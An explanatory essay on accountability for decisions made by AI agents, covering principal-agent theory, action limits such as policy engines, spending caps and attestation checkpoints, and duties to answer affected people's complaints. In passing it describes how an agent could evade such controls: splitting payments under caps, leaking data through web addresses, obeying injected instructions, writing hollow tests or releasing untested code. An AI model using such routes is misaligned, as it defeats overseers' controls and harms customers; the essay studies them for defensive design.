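# Accountability for decisions delegated to AI systems: action limits, duties to respond to feedback, and auditable delegation

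## What it means to delegate a decision and to be accountable for it

Companies, public bodies and individuals increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as making payments or editing files, as well as producing text. An agent may grant a refund, close an account, change a booking or release new software without anyone approving the step. Some of these decisions will be wrong, and the person harmed is often not the person who set the agent to work. Accountability for delegated decisions concerns who must then explain what happened, to whom, and what consequences can follow. Current proposals come from separate literatures in computer security, law and public administration, but they draw on some older ideas about delegation, most of which lawyers and economists developed for delegation between people.

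To delegate is to transfer authority to someone while continuing to supervise its use. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), traces the idea to the study of organisations, where people delegate because they lack the time, expertise or information to manage everything themselves. The delegator, whether a person or an organisation, keeps an interest in the outcome and can narrow or withdraw that authority. Responsibility can shift between the parties, but it stays with them. A manager can split a job into ten subtasks without settling who may spend money on them or who answers if one fails. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that delegation has to settle both.

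Delegation creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal (an employer, a shareholder, a voter) relies on an agent (an employee, a manager, a representative) who may have other interests and who knows things the principal does not. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the theory to AI and notes that this gap in knowledge exists both before and after hiring. A candidate knows more about their own competence than the employer does, and the employer often cannot tell afterwards whether the employee did the work well. Closing the gap costs money, and checking everything defeats the purpose of delegating. A conflict of interest makes the problem worse, but the problem can arise without one. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a principal with the same information as the agent could in theory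 write a contract that makes even a self-interested agent act as the principal wants, whereas an agent who shares all the principal's goals can still do something unwanted if the two know different things. The problem would therefore remain even if an AI agent had no aims except its user's.

That model has only two parties, but a delegated decision often affects a third. An affected person is anyone whose interests the decision touches, whether or not they use the system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the examples of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel and a workplace agent that edits a record several colleagues share. A contract that protects the delegator may give these people no protection.

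### Capability, authority and autonomy

A delegate's authority, meaning what the delegator has permitted, can be narrower than its capability, meaning what it is technically able to do. An accountant who holds the company's bank password, for example, is able to pay her own mortgage with it but isn't permitted to. Kolt takes this point from Tamar Frankel, a scholar of the law of trust and loyalty, who observed that a delegate is permitted to use a power for only some of the purposes it could serve. Professional norms and the fear of consequences keep people within their authority, but software has neither. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for an industry body that develops digital-identity standards, Bucci and Lu argue that designers must enforce the limits of a system's authority through access controls and checks at the moment of action. Without these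 safeguards, a system's actions are limited only by its technical capability.

An agent can accurately carry out a task that nobody authorised, and it can stay within its authority and still do damage because the delegator defined that authority badly. Defining it well is hard because software holds authority in the form of credentials and access tokens. A token that lets a program issue refunds usually leaves out the purposes and conditions that the manager had in mind. Human agents fill such gaps by interpretation. American agency law, as Kolt recounts it, requires an agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants and sometimes to go back and ask. Kolt's test case is a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction does not specify which platform the agent may use, which customers it may approach or what it may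 do to win them. Developers can train an agent to treat its user's goals as uncertain and to ask for clarification, so Bucci and Lu are probably too sweeping when they doubt that automated systems have the judgement to resolve such ambiguities. However, a delegator who relies on that training depends on the agent to recognise the limits of its own authority.

Authority is the range of actions a delegator permits, and autonomy is the freedom to choose among them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, uses this distinction to describe what an agent can do. A script that pays every invoice matching a purchase order can have the authority to move millions without any autonomy. A research agent that plans its own work inside a sealed-off test environment has a lot of autonomy but very little authority. A delegator who worries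 about damage can reduce either one without changing the other.

### Accountability as a relation to a forum

The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping and now covers almost anything good about an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European Union governance, Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition that a researcher could test against the facts. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

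In practice, the actor first informs the forum, then the two debate, and then the forum judges. A report that a company publishes voluntarily does not count as accountability because the company has no obligation to publish it. A press release addressed to the general public does not count either, because no particular body receives it and can reply. Scholars have disputed the last condition, that the actor may face consequences, and some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. He nonetheless prefers the milder word "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still be very effective at securing redress.

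The forum need not be the principal. Parliament delegates power to a minister and then questions the minister, but courts judge officials, and professional tribunals judge doctors, without having delegated anything to them. The definition is therefore useful for affected persons, who are not party to the contract between delegator and agent but may have a court, a regulator or an ombudsman to turn to.

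Bovens also separates accountability from control. Control includes orders, incentives and rules laid down in advance, while accountability works mainly through explanation after the event. A cap on what an AI agent can spend is therefore control, not accountability, because it doesn't require anyone to explain a decision. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, similarly distinguish control, which acts before or during an AI system's operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which mostly detects and repairs failures afterwards or sets policy. They add that oversight meant to prevent a failure still needs some control to act through, so an organisation usually needs both.

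Logs are the most commonly proposed way to make AI agents accountable. A log can serve as evidence before a forum, but on its own it meets hardly any of Bovens's conditions. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an operator may have a complete technical trace while the affected person is not told that an agent acted, has no reference number for the action and has no way to get it corrected. A tool history can also show that a message was sent without showing which request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed the message. Manheim and Homewood note that auditing a log for errors works only if the audit procedure can identify what happened.

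Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and coded what a reader could reconstruct from each. Records of the agent's actions were clearly visible in 37. Only one clearly showed a way to challenge an action and have it reviewed, and it was a general proposal for contestable AI rather than a description of a running agent. The sample was hand-picked, one person did most of the coding, and companies may have built complaint routes that they never described. Even so, the published work has focused much more on recording what agents do than on making someone answer for it.

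Naming a human owner for each agent supplies an actor who can be held accountable, but not a forum to which the owner must answer. It also does not ensure that the owner can give a useful account of the agent's decisions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes one such scheme, in which the owner issues a particular agent a signed digital credential that grants it listed permissions for a fixed period, and can revoke the credential early. Having a human owner matters because an AI agent can generate an explanation but has no money or career to lose.

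Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, show how the second failure happens. In their example, an employee in a public personnel office ranks job applicants with rating software. Her managers have pressed her to use it in every case, left her little time for anything else and not trained her in its limits. She uses it for a kind of post for which it does not work. When asked to justify a ranking, she truthfully answers that the software seemed the best available means, but that answer should not satisfy a reasonable listener. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that blaming or punishing her would not produce accountability either. The people who could explain the outcome are the managers who set her deadlines and perhaps the developer, and a rejected applicant may have no right to an answer from any of them.

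### What AI agents change

All of this can happen without a computer, and Loi and Spielkamp say the accountability problems they describe are not unique to AI. AI agents change how quickly the problems arise and how many people they affect.

The oldest worry is speed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned, in a passage that Kolt quotes, about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. Checking a payment or deletion afterward can help repair the harm but cannot prevent it, and people disagree about how well human reviewers can keep pace. Volume makes the problem worse, because an operator can copy a trained system as often as it likes, and every copy will misread a refund policy in the same way, whereas a clerk who misreads it makes mistakes only in their own cases.

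The gap between what software can do and what it is authorised to do is wider for general-purpose agents than for conventional business software, which is limited to its built-in functions. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent released in January 2025, used a web browser as a person would, by typing, clicking and scrolling. Such an agent can access anything that the user's open sessions and stored passwords give access to. In an example from Shi and DiFranzo, the instruction "update the project" does not by itself authorise an agent to edit a co-worker's record or read an unrelated message, though the browser may allow both. Because such an agent works out its approach while it runs, the delegator may also be unable to list in advance the permissions a task will need.

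The traditional remedies are also less effective with AI agents. Bonuses and penalties work on people because people want things for themselves. Kolt doubts that they would work on AI agents, and warns that giving an agent its own financial interest would recreate the conflicts that agency law exists to manage. Bonuses also do not correct incompetence in unfamiliar situations, which causes much of the harm.

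Accountability is also harder to assign when several parties contribute to a decision. One company trains the model, a vendor builds a product on it, an operator configures the product and connects it to live accounts, and a user gives it instructions. Bovens calls the equivalent difficulty in government the "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Forums have dealt with this by holding to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any one member on behalf of all, or each individual for their own contribution. Judging individual contributions is the fairest approach and requires the most evidence. Holding the organisation to account avoids having to identify the individuals responsible, but it works less well when the contributors belong to four different companies.

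Agents lengthen the chain further by passing work to other agents. Kolt writes that, under the common law, a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. Software agents can create subagents routinely. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from organisation theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the start passes to the end unquestioned. Bucci and Lu note that if no one can later reconstruct the sequence of grants of authority, the basis for the final action becomes unclear.

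### A wrongly closed account

A hypothetical retailer lets an AI agent decide refund claims. The agent decides 2,000 claims a day and may pay up to $100 on each, so its payments cannot exceed $200,000 a day. It may also close accounts it flags for abuse. It closes the account of a customer who has not abused the refund system.

Action limits are rules outside the AI model that block, cap or set conditions on what the agent does, regardless of the model's output about a customer. A feedback duty would require the retailer to receive the customer's objection, answer it with reasons by a deadline and correct any mistakes. Auditable delegation would let a third party check who authorised the closure, what that authority covered and what the agent did. An older approach is to have a person approve serious decisions before they take effect, or to keep some of them away from AI systems altogether.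 Others would leave the choice of safeguards largely to the retailer and rely on liability for harm and outside auditors to make it careful.

These positions differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether action limits work in practice, since agents and outsiders may find ways around them. The second is whether people can review decisions as fast as AI systems make them, because the case for human approval largely depends on this. The third is whether complaints and records lead to corrections.

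## The case for limiting what an AI system can do

Advocates of action limits want to control what an AI agent does without having to understand why it does it. They start from how institutions treat powerful people. Before a doctor prescribes a controlled drug, for example, a hospital checks the patient's record, possible interactions with other drugs and the doctor's registration, and it gets each fact from a source other than the doctor. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) argues that institutions have governed physicians, judges and financial officers this way, requiring independent evidence at the point of action and leaving their deliberation alone. An AI agent could likewise plan freely, while software outside the model allowed or blocked each consequential action.

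The comparison is only partly right, because institutions do examine reasoning, and they judge people as well as acts. Judges usually have to give written reasons, which appeal courts read. A doctor's registration is a check on the prescriber rather than the prescription, and a doctor who misuses it can lose it. There is still a narrower argument for limiting AI systems, which is that an outsider has no dependable way to read an AI model's intentions, but anyone can check whether a payment exceeds $100.

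### Roots in computer security

The idea of checking actions at a fixed point is more than fifty years old. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and worried that a hostile user could write a program to take over the machine's controls. The panel that studied the problem noted that every known "tiger team", a group whose job was to try to break in, had succeeded. Even a failed attempt would have proved little, because testing cannot show that no flaws remain. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) concluded that designers had to build security in from the start, since there was little chance of adding it to a finished system. The study is the usual source for the reference monitor, a piece of software that stands between programs and the resources they use. It must check every request, resist tampering and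 be simple enough for someone to verify that it works.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles that security engineers still use. The best known is least privilege, giving a program only the powers it needs for its job. Two others are refusing access unless a rule grants it and checking every access to every object. The paper also recommends requiring more than one party's agreement for sensitive operations. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* illustrate this with the launch of a missile.

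Least privilege involves guesswork when the agent is general-purpose, because its needs are hard to list in advance. The delegator may grant powers the agent never uses, or so few that it keeps stopping for lack of permission.

### The market access rule and Knight Capital

Stock markets faced the problem of fast automated decisions well before AI agents existed. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, for brokers with direct access to exchanges. *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders of the wrong price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. They must block any order that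 does not meet the legal requirements that apply before it is sent. With a narrow exception, the broker must keep direct control of all these checks, so a customer cannot loosen the limits on its own trading. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The standard example of why such limits matter is Knight Capital, a large US broker that lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012 because of a software fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out orders. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting reused by the new code switched it back on. Knight had since moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders regardless of how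 many shares it had already traded. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account in which these positions piled up, but had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic stop would have acted almost at once. Knight relied instead on people watching a display that did not show the limits and ran late when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing, and engineers tried to fix the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function on those as well. The SEC (2013) also found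 that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

The Knight case is good evidence that people cannot replace an automatic stop when software acts as fast as Knight's did. It is weaker evidence that limits work, because the relevant limit was never connected. Knight's router also could not look for another route to the market, whereas an AI agent that is refused may try something else. Tests and incident records are needed to determine whether limits hold when an agent does this.

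### Kinds of limit

The market access rule contains most of the kinds of limit that people now propose for AI agents. The simplest forbids an action outright, as the rule does when the law bars a trader from a particular security. A retailer might forbid its agent to delete customer records. Such a limit is easy to check, but the agent may get the same result by, for instance, overwriting every field in a record. A cap per action limits the size of a single order or refund, but an agent can get around it by splitting a large one into several small ones. Caps on totals and rates limit what many actions add up to over a day or a minute. They are the main protection against mistakes that software repeats quickly, but they require a running count.

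Time windows restrict when an agent may act or how long its permission lasts. A retailer could suspend automatic refunds overnight, when no staff are on duty to notice a fault, and issue the agent credentials that expire each evening. Conditions make an action depend on a fact, such as whether the customer has returned the goods. Conditions are the most precise kind of limit and the hardest to enforce, because someone has to verify the fact.

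A delegator can also sort actions into tiers according to how much damage they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Subbarayalu, in *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, a guide by a consultant at PwC, rates each type of action on six variables. They are how many systems it touches, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly, its financial and legal impact, the sensitivity of the data and whether it commits the organisation to something. The ratings place the action on one of five levels:

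1. The agent only recommends.
2. The agent acts within preset bounds.
3. The agent acts and a person reviews the result straight away, while there is still time to reverse it.
4. The agent prepares the action and a named person approves it.
5. A person takes the final step.

Each action is assigned its own level, so one agent can work at all five. Subbarayalu describes an insurer's AI agent that confirmed in writing that a customer's policy included protection against a 5% loss. The policy had no such protection, and the insurer found out three weeks later. The agent was allowed to read the product information, but nobody had decided whether it could make written promises. Subbarayalu's scheme puts reading on the first level and written confirmation on the fourth.

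An action can be reversible for one party but not for another. The retailer can reopen a closed account in seconds, so it might put closures on the third level. But reopening the account does not restore a delivery or discount that the customer lost in the meantime.

### How a policy engine checks a request

Enforcing a limit requires checking each request before the action happens. Usually, the agent cannot reach the payment system directly. It sends its request to a gateway, which passes it to a policy engine, software that checks the request against written rules and returns permit or deny. Only permitted requests reach the payment system.

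AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made a service of this kind generally available in March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes how security and compliance staff can write rules without changing the agent's code. They can draft a rule in ordinary language, which the service converts into Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action. It specifies the action, the thing acted on and a "principal", and it can add conditions. In computer security, a principal is whoever receives an authorisation, which is nearly the reverse of the term's meaning in economics.

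The engine considers every rule that applies to a request. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a single matching "forbid" is enough for a refusal. If there is none, the engine needs at least one matching "permit" to allow the request. If no rule matches, the engine refuses the request by default. This is known as default deny, and it covers actions that the rule writers never thought of. If the retailer connects a new tool to its agent and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent cannot use the tool.

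AWS illustrates the format with a refund tool. Its stated requirement is that only a user called John may process refunds, and only for $500 or less. The printed rule permits only amounts below $500, so the engine would block John from processing a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless, but a policy engine would enforce a rule containing a serious error just as strictly.

Cedar evaluates each request using only the request and the information that arrives with it. That is enough to cap a single refund. To cap a daily total, another program has to keep a running count, including payments still in progress, and attach it to each request. Suppose the retailer sets a daily total of $30,000, the agent has already paid out $29,950, and 50 requests for $50 arrive together. If Cedar checks them all against the same figure, it permits every one and the total reaches $32,450. Some of Knight's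 position limits had a similar flaw, because they left out orders that Knight had sent but the market had not yet filled.

Developers could instead write the limits into the agent's instructions, which takes less work. Subbarayalu warns that later instructions can override them, including ones an attacker has hidden in a document or email the agent reads. AWS gives the same reason for placing the checkpoint outside both the model and the application, where the model cannot bypass it. But the checkpoint covers only traffic that passes through the gateway, so an agent that also holds a password for the payment system can access that system without being checked.

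*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) treats this as a general problem. Any system that acts on the world has one boundary around what it can do and another around what its rules cover, and different people usually maintain the two. Actions that the system can take but no rule covers are a risk. Rules about things the system cannot do are "theater", which protects nobody and may falsely reassure managers. In McCann's example, an agent has tools for email, database queries and web browsing, and a filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive data. The agent can still leak data from the database by putting it in a web address and visiting that address. The filter also checks subject lines for credit card numbers, which the agent cannot access.

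McCann argues that adding filters will never fully close the gap, citing Rice's theorem, a 1953 proof that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to complying with a refund policy, since some programs comply and others don't. McCann proposes checking each action the agent requests instead of analysing its program. The agent's code may only compute, and it outputs a structured description of the action it requests. A single checkpoint reads the description and either performs the action or refuses. Comparing an $80 refund request with a $100 cap is trivial and doesn't require predicting everything the program might do.

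The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. It does not by itself show that filters must let violations through, because a checker can refuse whatever it cannot verify. A single checkpoint guarantees that a check takes place, but not that the check is adequate. If the rules permitted browsing to any address, the disguised data in McCann's example would pass through the checkpoint. McCann accepts this limitation and says that such a system will faithfully enforce a bad policy.

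### Actions that need outside evidence

Some conditions depend on facts that the agent's request does not contain. For example, a request to release new software looks the same whether or not the software passed its tests. In Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal for these cases, the agent cannot carry out certain high-risk actions itself. It instead acts as a courier, collecting signed evidence and taking it to a checkpoint called the hub.

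The agent first declares the action it intends to take. The hub returns a random identifier for that request and a list of required attestations, which are signed statements from independent sources that particular facts hold. The agent then contacts each source, which checks one fact and signs a statement containing its own name, the result, the request's identifier and an expiry time. The agent cannot forge a statement because it does not have the source's signing key, and it cannot reuse an old one because the identifier would not match.

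When the agent returns with the statements, the hub checks that none is missing and verifies their signatures, identifiers and expiry times. It then compares the attested facts with a written policy, which is deterministic, so the same facts always produce the same decision. If the facts satisfy the policy, the hub either performs the action or gives the agent a capability token, a signed permit with a narrow scope. Otherwise it refuses. It records the decision in a tamper-evident log, where later changes to any entry can be detected. A completed action also produces a signed receipt, which the policy for a later action can require. The retailer could use this to ensure that its agent always sends a customer a warning before closing their account.

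Salfeld-Nebgen's main example is an agent that has finished a software feature and wants to release it. The hub needs statements from the system that runs the tests, the code-review system and a security scanner. The policy permits the release only if all of these conditions hold:

- The tests passed, and they covered at least 80% of the code.
- The change has at least two approvals and no unresolved review comments.
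- The scanner found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.

In the example, the testing system reports a pass with 94.2% coverage. The hub would permit the release if there were also two approvals, no open comments and a clean scan. It would refuse the release with only one approval, because high coverage cannot make up for a missing reviewer. If the scanner's statement were missing, the hub would reject the request before checking it against the policy.

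These conditions are only as good as what they measure. An agent that writes its own tests can write ones that run most of the code but check almost nothing, and the testing system will correctly report that they passed. The policy counts approvals but does not specify who may give them. The testing system's sample statement also does not identify which version of the code was tested, so unless the hub ties each request to one version, an agent could have one version tested and release another.

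Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several weaknesses. The hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true, so an attacker who takes over a source or steals its key defeats every condition that source covers. The proposal depends on the sources being honest and secure but offers no way to ensure this. Facts can also change between the check and the action, for example if someone revokes a licence. Expiry times shorten that gap. Where a fact can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a very short expiry or a second check just before the action. Collecting the evidence adds delay and engineering work, which Salfeld-Nebgen considers worthwhile for high-stakes actions but perhaps not for routine ones. The retailer might therefore require attestations for closing accounts and rely on simple caps for refunds. It would still have to decide which actions are high-risk and what evidence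 each one needs.

A more serious weakness is that an agent can divide a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the policy. Salfeld-Nebgen replies that human institutions have the same problem, since a doctor can follow procedure and still write a prescription for an illegitimate purpose. He suggests adding human review of unusual patterns. The comparison is accurate, but a doctor who does this repeatedly risks her career, and she can write only so many prescriptions in a day. Neither restraint applies to an agent, so attestations should be combined with caps on what an agent can do in total.

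### Combining rules from several parties

An AI agent that issues refunds is usually subject to more than one set of rules. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) describe AgentBound, a framework for combining them. They point out that an agent permitted to issue refunds up to a certain amount may still need a manager's approval or the customer's consent for a particular refund, or may have to wait until a blackout period ends.

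AgentBound collects a judgement from each of three sources: the permission the agent holds, the owner's rules for its behaviour and the rules of the site where the action will take effect. Each judgement contains a verdict (permit, review or deny), any constraints and obligations, and a record of which version of the rules was used. AgentBound then applies the strictest of the three verdicts, together with all the constraints and obligations.

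Suppose the agent has permission to refund up to $100. The retailer's rules lower the maximum to $75 in December and send every refund to a manager, and the payment site requires a notice to the customer. For a $70 refund in December, the combined verdict is review, with two obligations, so the refund can go ahead once the manager has approved it and the notice has gone out. An $80 refund cannot go ahead even if the manager approves it, because an approval can meet an obligation but cannot raise a cap.

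For agents that run on a schedule, AgentBound issues a new short-lived permission before each run and ties it to the current version of the owner's rules. If the retailer tightens a rule on Monday, the tighter rule applies to Tuesday's run without anyone authorising the agent again.

Under this method, a new rule can make the system refuse more, but can never permit something that was previously blocked. The drawback is that a badly written rule from any of the three sources will block legitimate refunds until someone corrects it. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark that would measure, among other things, the share of violations that get through. They give no results yet, so it is unclear how often AgentBound would wrongly permit or refuse an action.

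### Limits that change with the evidence

A fixed limit takes no account of how well an agent has performed. Subbarayalu recommends adjusting an agent's authority according to evidence such as how often staff reverse its actions, and deciding before any incident what will trigger a reduction. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a formula for decisions where an organisation has both an AI recommendation and one from an established method, which serves as the reference:

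executed decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and represents the authority the organisation gives the AI system. Dixon's test case is investment. If the AI system recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares and the reference method recommends 40%, an α of 0.25 gives 45%.

To choose α, the organisation weighs the expected benefit of following the AI system against several costs. One of them is a measure that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

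Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H is the organisation's uncertainty about current conditions, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain). D measures how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the loss it expects given those beliefs. With H at 0.5, D at 0.2 and C at $10 million, Belief-at-Risk is $6 million. If surprising news raises D to 1 and nothing else changes, Belief-at-Risk rises to $10 million. Dixon proves that, under stated assumptions, a rise in Belief-at-Risk never increases the AI system's authority.

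Dixon also proves that the AI system cannot gain authority merely by reporting more confidence if everything else stays the same. This condition matters because the organisation's beliefs depend partly on probabilities that the AI system supplies. If the system wrongly treats one outcome as almost certain, H falls towards zero, which lowers Belief-at-Risk. The organisation would have to detect this overconfidence from the system's past accuracy, which Dixon's policy tracks separately.

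In simulations, Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones. The policy scored highest when the AI system was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the system was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions towards the reference did better. The comparison somewhat favours Dixon's policy, because the scoring penalised giving the AI system authority at risky moments, which the policy is designed to avoid.

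The formula works for quantities, such as the share of a fund to invest. An account is either open or closed, so for closures the retailer could adjust the agent's authority only by changing a cap or moving the action to another tier. The retailer would also need a ceiling that good performance cannot raise. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) includes such a ceiling in a scheme that lets affected people influence how much computing power an agent receives. More support gives the agent more computing power, up to a maximum set by safety evaluations. The scheme is restricted to agents whose effects are reversible and grow with the computing power they use. It would suit a refund agent poorly, because a large refund takes no more computing power than a small one.

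### Working the refund limits

With only the $100 cap per claim, the hypothetical retailer could lose $200,000 a day if a fault made its agent approve all 2,000 claims for the maximum amount. Suppose the agent normally pays out $24,000 a day, and the retailer adds a $30,000 limit on total daily payouts and a limit of $150 per customer in any 30 days.

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
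| $100 per refund | A single refund of $5,000 | 2,000 refunds of $100 in a day; a $300 payment split into three |
| $30,000 a day in total | Any loss above $30,000 in one day | One customer taking the whole amount with 300 claims; the same loss every day, or $900,000 in 30 days |
| $150 per customer in 30 days | One customer taking more than $150, including by splitting a payment | A fraudster with 200 accounts, who can still take $30,000 |

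The daily total reduces the loss on the worst possible day by 85%, but partly by making honest customers wait. If claims arrive evenly around the clock and a fault pays $100 on each, the agent reaches the total after 300 payments, or about 3.6 hours, and the other 1,700 customers have to wait. With an hourly cap of $3,000, the agent would take ten hours to reach the total, which would give staff more time to notice the fault. The cap per customer also has a drawback, because someone with two genuine refunds of $90 and $80 would exceed it.

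None of these limits tests whether a claim is valid. The agent could pay 1,200 unfounded claims of $20 each, and the day's total would be a normal $24,000. The retailer could require the warehouse to confirm that the goods were returned before the agent pays a refund. This would stop refunds to people who kept what they bought, but it would not help with claims for parcels that never arrived, because there would be no return to confirm.

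Spending caps also do not protect customers from having their accounts wrongly closed by the agent. Closing an account or refusing a refund costs the retailer nothing at the time, so neither counts towards the caps. Limiting the agent to 20 closures a day would contain a fault that would otherwise close thousands of accounts, but it would not prevent a single wrongful closure, and the retailer might not learn of that closure unless the customer had some way to object.

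## The case for a duty to respond to feedback

In the hypothetical retailer example, the agent wrongly closed a customer's account. The customer may have evidence that the retailer lacks, such as a courier's receipt for a returned parcel that the warehouse never logged. A duty to respond to feedback would give her a way to present it and get the mistake corrected. Many advocates of such a duty also make the broader claim that power over people is legitimate only if they can question its use and get a reasoned answer.

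Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies this claim to AI. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, meaning that the people subject to a power believe its holders have a right to it. An accurate system can therefore lack legitimacy. Social media companies, for example, gave far more people an audience but still faced a public backlash over a few firms deciding what everyone sees. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they have had a say and received an explanation they can follow.

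Defining legitimacy as belief is a problem because belief can be easy to produce. Abiri cites a study in China in which the forms of law alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made respondents see even online censorship as more legitimate. A retailer could likewise make customers feel heard with a courteous appeals page that never leads to a reopened account. Abiri opposes such empty procedures and wants appeals that change outcomes. However, the stronger reason for real review is that some customers' objections are correct, and without review those customers suffer for the retailer's mistakes, whether or not they believe the process is legitimate.

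### What courts require of government agencies

US administrative law deals with a similar problem, because Congress gives power to agencies that know more about their subjects than legislators or judges do. Before adopting most rules, an agency must publish a proposal and invite comments. The agency can reject the comments, but it must respond to significant ones, meaning those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were right. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court considered a rule on how processors must heat smoked fish to prevent botulism. Commenters had warned the Food and Drug Administration that the required heat would ruin smoked whitefish as a product, and the agency had not answered them. The court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor.

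Courts also examine an agency's reasons. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected regulators' decision to scrap a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The regulators had concluded that drivers would detach the belts, but had not explained why they did not require airbags instead. The judges could identify this omission without deciding whether airbags were worth the money.

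Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, concludes from cases like these that procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A judge who cannot assess an agency's science can still check whether the agency gave reasons and considered the evidence. Caputo would apply this to AI systems that help govern AI, for instance by proposing the risk level at which a new model needs thorough testing, or by dividing computing power among users. These systems would have to give reasons for their decisions and respond to comments from the public, who often know things the decision-maker does not. Some choices, such as military uses of autonomous AI, might stay with people or require their close direction.

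Caputo accepts that administrative law fits AI governance badly in many places, including the giving of reasons. Courts expect an agency to defend a decision on the grounds it relied on, and reject justifications that its lawyers think of later. An AI model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with what determined its output. Caputo hopes that monitoring AI systems' written reasoning and studying their internal workings will show researchers more about why those systems act than anyone can learn about why officials do. But nobody can yet guarantee that a model's stated reasons are the real ones, so checking that a model gave reasons proves less than checking that an agency did.

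The comment process is also designed for general rules, whereas closing an account is a decision about one person. A closer precedent is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), where the Supreme Court set out a test for what procedure the government owes someone before taking away a benefit. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the cost to the government. By that test, closing an account calls for more procedure than refusing an $8 refund.

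The most important difference is that courts routinely review what agencies do, but a retailer's customer can sue only if a contract or statute gives her grounds. Companies sometimes create a substitute for court review. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews the company's decisions about what users may post and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri notes that the board has improved transparency, but that its dependence on Meta can restrict its access to data and its influence over what happens next. A forum that the retailer sets up, pays for and can ignore would have the same weakness.

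### The parts of a feedback duty

The duty has to specify who may object. Limiting objections to the holder of the account under suspicion would exclude, for example, a relative whose own account the agent closed because the two shared an address. The duty should also let people object through a representative, such as a consumer group, which can notice when many members have the same complaint.

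People can object to a decision only if they know about it. The notice should state that an AI agent made the decision, give the reasons and explain how to challenge it. It should arrive by the time the decision takes effect, since a customer who discovers the closure when an order fails may already have suffered the harm.

Abiri recommends short, published deadlines and says that silence should not count as a refusal. Otherwise, an understaffed retailer could reject objections by ignoring them. A stricter rule would automatically reopen the account if the retailer missed the deadline. This would give the retailer a strong incentive to reply, but fraudsters could get accounts reopened by sending more objections than the staff could handle.

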